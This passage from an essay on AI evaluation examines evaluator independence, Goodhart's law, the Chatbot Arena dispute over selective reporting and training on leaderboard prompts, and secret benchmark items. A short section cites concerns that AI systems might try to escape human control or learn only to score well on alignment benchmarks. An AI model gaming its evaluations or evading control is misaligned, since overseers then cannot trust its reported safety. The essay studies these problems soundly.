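The third row suits a programmer who can quickly test each attempt and discard the bad ones. The last row suits a company whose agent will do the same job repeatedly without anyone checking its work. The guide recommends that evaluators choose and document a method of combining attempts that reflects the construct, but it doesn't specify which method to use.

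Of the four things evaluators can agree on, the network has made the most progress on procedure, at least for automated tests of capability. Its members share much of their vocabulary, although NIST's draft uses "performance optimisation" for what they call "capability elicitation". The guide also notes that other people use "evaluation" and "benchmark" differently. The choice of metric depends on the objective. The guide does not cover thresholds.

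Ana and Ben would need a much more specific agreement to get the same number, apart from sampling error. It would have to fix the model version, host, prompt, settings, item pool, number of attempts and scoring. Such an agreement would be useful for tracking one product over time, but it would be a poor rule to apply to every evaluation, because the employer can use both results. Ben's result shows what the employer would get by installing the screener today, while Ana's shows that a better prompt and more reasoning could add about 14 points, which the employer could ask the vendor to deliver before signing the contract.

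## Whether agreement on a metric shows that the metric is good

The argument's fifth premise ends with the claim that what evaluators adopt is good. The usual reason for believing this is that several competent people are unlikely to make the same mistake. But that is true only if their errors are independent, meaning one evaluator's mistake doesn't make the others more likely to make it too.

### Three auditors who agree

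Suppose an employer can choose between two robustness tests for résumé screeners. One of them is better at predicting how screeners will cope with real applicants' files, and at the start each test is equally likely to be that one. Ana, Ben and a third auditor, Carla, each have a 70% chance of picking it. If they work separately:

all three right: 0.7³ = 0.343

all three wrong: 0.3³ = 0.027

chance that they are right if they agree: 0.343 ÷ (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.93

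If Ben and Carla copied Ana, the three will also agree, but the chance that they are right is still 70%. An employer who thinks copying and separate work are equally likely should put the chance at 76%. That is much closer to 70% than to 93% because copying always produces agreement, while auditors who work separately all agree only 37% of the time. The employer should therefore be slightly suspicious of a group of auditors that agrees on every question.

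The calculation also assumes that each auditor does better than chance. If a common misconception leaves each with a 40% chance of being right, then when three independent auditors agree, they are right only 23% of the time. The calculation further assumes that there is a right answer. One test can predict failures better than another, but no fact of that kind settles whether an employer owes applicants equal selection rates.

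### How independent evaluators are

The July guide from NAAIMES points evaluators to the same two collections of ready-made tests, and NAAIMES members worked partly from one American draft. If evaluators shared a program that cut off long answers, they would all get the same wrong score. The institutes that tested Llama 3.1 on GSM8K found their error because their programs differed.

Shared software can still be worth having, since bugs are easier to find in a program that hundreds of people use. If it raised each auditor's chance of being right from 70% to 85% but made all their errors identical, one auditor using it would be right more often than a majority vote of three independent auditors without it, which is right 78% of the time. But an employer who hired a second and third auditor using the same software would gain no further accuracy.

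Money and access may also lead evaluators to make the same errors. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. The paper could trace only the funding that organisations disclose.

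Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers largely control what evaluators test, who the evaluators are, who pays and what the public learns. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but there have already been tensions over publishing findings.

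Paid evaluators can be honest and still agree because of how they were chosen. Suppose ten honest evaluators differ in how strict they are, and a developer hires the three who were most lenient last time. Their agreement that a model is safe is then due as much to the developer's choice as to the model.

New American laws address parts of this problem. A law California passed in September 2026 lets evaluators earn an official designation by showing expertise and independence, but it doesn't require developers to hire them. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes that developers pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depends on the company it is assessing. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for public money and legal protection from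 developers' influence. A common fund would remove the incentive to please one client, though evaluators might still hesitate to offend the whole industry. Public funding avoids that problem but exposes evaluators to changes of government, as NIST's experience with its risk framework shows.

### Goodhart's law

A metric that evaluators chose independently and well can still stop working once everybody uses it. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. People usually shorten this to the rule that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

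The impact ratio is easy to raise without making a screener fairer. The résumé screener advanced 30% of men and 22.5% of women, a ratio of 0.75. If the vendor made it reject four more men, the men's rate would fall to 28% and the ratio would rise to just over 0.80. The screener would then pass the four-fifths rule, though no more women would get interviews. A higher ratio may well have been a sign of a fairer screener before vendors tried to raise it, but it would stop being one if the vendor raised it this way.

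*Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, from the University of Oxford, includes a researcher's account of a public challenge in which participants found ways to raise their safety scores without building safer tools. The organisers revised the metric for the following year and tried to find the loopholes before the participants did.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a popular public ranking of language models, now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. A statistical technique called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores by giving each AI model a strength:

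chance that A beats B = A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

On the scale Arena uses for its scores, a model that is 50 points ahead of another should win about 57% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied two million contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in these contests. The researchers found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the model that then became public ranked second.

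Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, as it did when Ana picked the best of 20 prompts. The size of this effect on Arena is disputed. Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in a simulation, although a summary box in the same paper gives 100 points for ten. Arena replied that the gain is only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical critique, objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve, so the result depended entirely on the width the researchers chose for the curve. Singh and colleagues' paper now describes a simulation of individual contests.

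Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how far the versions' scores spread out. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 50 is 2.25 above it:

best of 50 versions, standard deviation of 5 points: 2.25 × 5 = 11

best of 20 versions, standard deviation of 27 points: 1.87 × 27 = 50

The critique tested identical copies, whose scores differ only by luck, and fresh votes will remove any gain from picking the highest-scoring copy. A developer's versions are usually not identical, and if one really appeals more to Arena's voters, its advantage will last.

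Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. But a buyer who reads only the ranking would still see four competitors between the two copies.

The paper's other main complaint is about data. Developers that host their own models receive every prompt that visitors send to those models and can train on them. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received about 30%. Prompts also repeat, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

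To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site.

| Share of training data from Arena | Contests won on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The training more than doubled the model's win rate on Arena-style prompts but did not improve its general knowledge. Arena objected that a language model had judged these contests, whereas people vote on the real site. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard scores and Arena's rankings. Arena's objection is fair, because Goodhart's law is a reason to doubt that the correlation holds for a model trained on this kind of prompt. The experiment shows that a developer can train a model to score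 higher on ArenaHard, but not how many places the model would gain on Arena.

Arena disputes other claims too, saying that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that open models made up 40.9% of the platform when open-weight models such as Llama are counted.

Arena's operators also argue, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that if testing helps developers adapt models to the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". A metric that measured exactly what users need would be a good target, but people who vote after reading two answers may prefer a confident, friendly one to a correct one. Meta customised the Llama 4 version it entered in 2025 for human preference, and Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer.

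Arena has since tightened its rules. If a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* makes scores provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. A policy that Arena updated in April 2026 requires developers to confirm in writing that they will release the same model they tested, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if it differs. These rules address lucky scores and swapped models. Singh and colleagues also wanted Arena to publish the scores of abandoned versions, which would show readers how many attempts preceded a result. Arena replied that it publishes results only for publicly available models.

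Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026). The same article reports Arena's view that the industry needs a neutral third party to measure how models perform for real users. Arena's customers include the developers it ranks, so its neutrality will depend on rules like the ones above.

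### A simulated market for AI models

Keeping test items secret can make a metric harder to aim at. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effects in a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders and the news media. Each simulation runs for 40 monthly rounds. Developers start with a rough idea of which abilities each benchmark rewards, refine it from their scores and shift their training budgets accordingly. Consumers choose a model partly by its scores, but their satisfaction depends on what the model can do for them.

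The researchers measured the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs the benchmark matches best. In a simulation where language models played the developers, funders and regulator, making all the test items private narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

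Secrecy can make a benchmark worse. As a simplified example, suppose a model scores 80 on reasoning and 50 on knowledge, and a benchmark's private items depend on a slightly different mix of these abilities than its public items do.

| | Reasoning benchmark | Clinical benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Score on public items | 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74 | 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56 |
| Score on private items | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 | 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62 |
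| Consumers' satisfaction | 65 | 53 |
| Gap with public items | 9 | 3 |
| Gap with private items | 3 | 9 |

Scoring on the private clinical items gives more credit for reasoning, which developers have worked hard to improve, so the score rises even though the model is no more useful to a doctor.

No one knows whether real private items differ from public ones in this way. Dave and colleagues built the difference into their simulation, and the stable pattern disappeared when they gave the private items the same mix as the public ones. The choice of benchmarks also affected the results. In runs where developers followed fixed rules, the clinical and legal benchmarks never got worse if the market began with a benchmark of specialist knowledge. Measuring satisfaction only among the consumers who care most about safety reversed the result for 4 of the 13 benchmarks.

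The rule-based runs and the language-model runs agreed on the direction of change for 12 of the 13 benchmarks. However, the two sets of runs were not fully independent, because both used the same scoring rules. As the researchers acknowledge, their agreement is therefore not evidence that those rules are realistic.

A simulation like this can show that an outcome follows from certain assumptions, and it lets researchers change one thing while holding the rest fixed, which nobody can do in the real market. It can't show how often the outcome occurs, and Dave and colleagues describe their results as hypotheses. Their hypothesis about private items is easy to act on, because an evaluator can give public and private items to the same models and check whether both sets reward the same strengths before replacing one with the other.

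### One standard metric or several

The best argument for standardising early is that people already compare scores, whether or not they are comparable. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that readers compare each new score with the last one, although developers often produced the two under very different conditions. Evaluators can also share the cost of building and checking a common test.

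The other argument is accountability. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that companies use evaluation results to decide whether to release or withdraw a system, so auditors need to be able to inspect the tests, thresholds and scoring rules. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Taylor, who set up the American government's AI testing centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, calls for public, standardised testing tools because models are improving faster than people's ability to check them.

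Developers can easily leave an evaluator's finding unanswered. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings about leading models from 449 outside evaluation reports. Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) received no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it or crediting the evaluator. If everyone had agreed on a test and a threshold beforehand, a company would find it harder to treat a bad result as one team's opinion.

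The case against standardising early is that nobody knows the right test yet. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues this about the risk that AI systems will escape human control. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape, and when a developer reports a good score on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Auditors who checked compliance with a standard now might only be certifying that a company had used a poor test correctly. Competing metrics let evaluators learn which works best. Translation researchers could discover COMET's weaknesses because they were still comparing it with BLEU and other metrics.

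Several metrics together are also harder to game than one. The vendor raised its impact ratio by rejecting four more men. If those men were qualified, rejecting them also raised the share of qualified applicants rejected, and an auditor who reported both figures would see this.

This protection disappears if vendors can choose which metric to report. Suppose an unfair screener has a 20% chance of passing each of five independent fairness tests. If the vendor must choose one test in advance and report its result, the screener passes 20% of the time. If the vendor can run all five and publish only the best result, the screener passes 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Singh and colleagues found the same problem in Arena's private tests. People who want several metrics therefore need a common reporting rule as much as people who want a single metric do.

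### Compromises

The most promising compromise is a standard report with several required metrics. Every audit of a hiring tool could include the same short set, such as the impact ratio and the share of qualified applicants rejected in each group, and auditors could add others. ISED's Canadian guidance would fit this arrangement, because evaluators who follow it choose their own metric and justify the choice. A small business would still have to read several numbers, but it could compare each with the corresponding number for another product.

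Private or rotating items can protect tests. Arena's items rotate because visitors keep writing new ones, but some prompts are repeated, so this protection is incomplete. Private items are also exposed when a developer runs its own model, because it can see whatever an evaluator sends. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need to protect their test items just as developers need to protect their models.

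In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced an attempt to do both at Google DeepMind, using secure computing environments (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The pilot used a small model from 2025, and the developer had agreed to take part. Both evaluators used the same software, so a fault in it could have affected both results. Their prompts came from different sources, however, so a badly written set would have misled only one of them.

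Standards could also have expiry dates. A regulator might adopt a robustness test for two years and, before renewing it, ask several teams that had no part in choosing it to check separately whether it still predicts how well screening software handles real résumés. If the average score had risen from 70 to 90 but the software still misread 12% of real résumés, vendors would probably have learned to pass the test without making their products more robust. The regulator could then run both the old test and its replacement for a year so that employers could compare new scores with old ones.

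Agreement among those teams would be good evidence for the fifth premise, because they would have tested the metric separately and after vendors had begun optimizing for it. The original decision to adopt the test shows at most that it was a good choice two years earlier.
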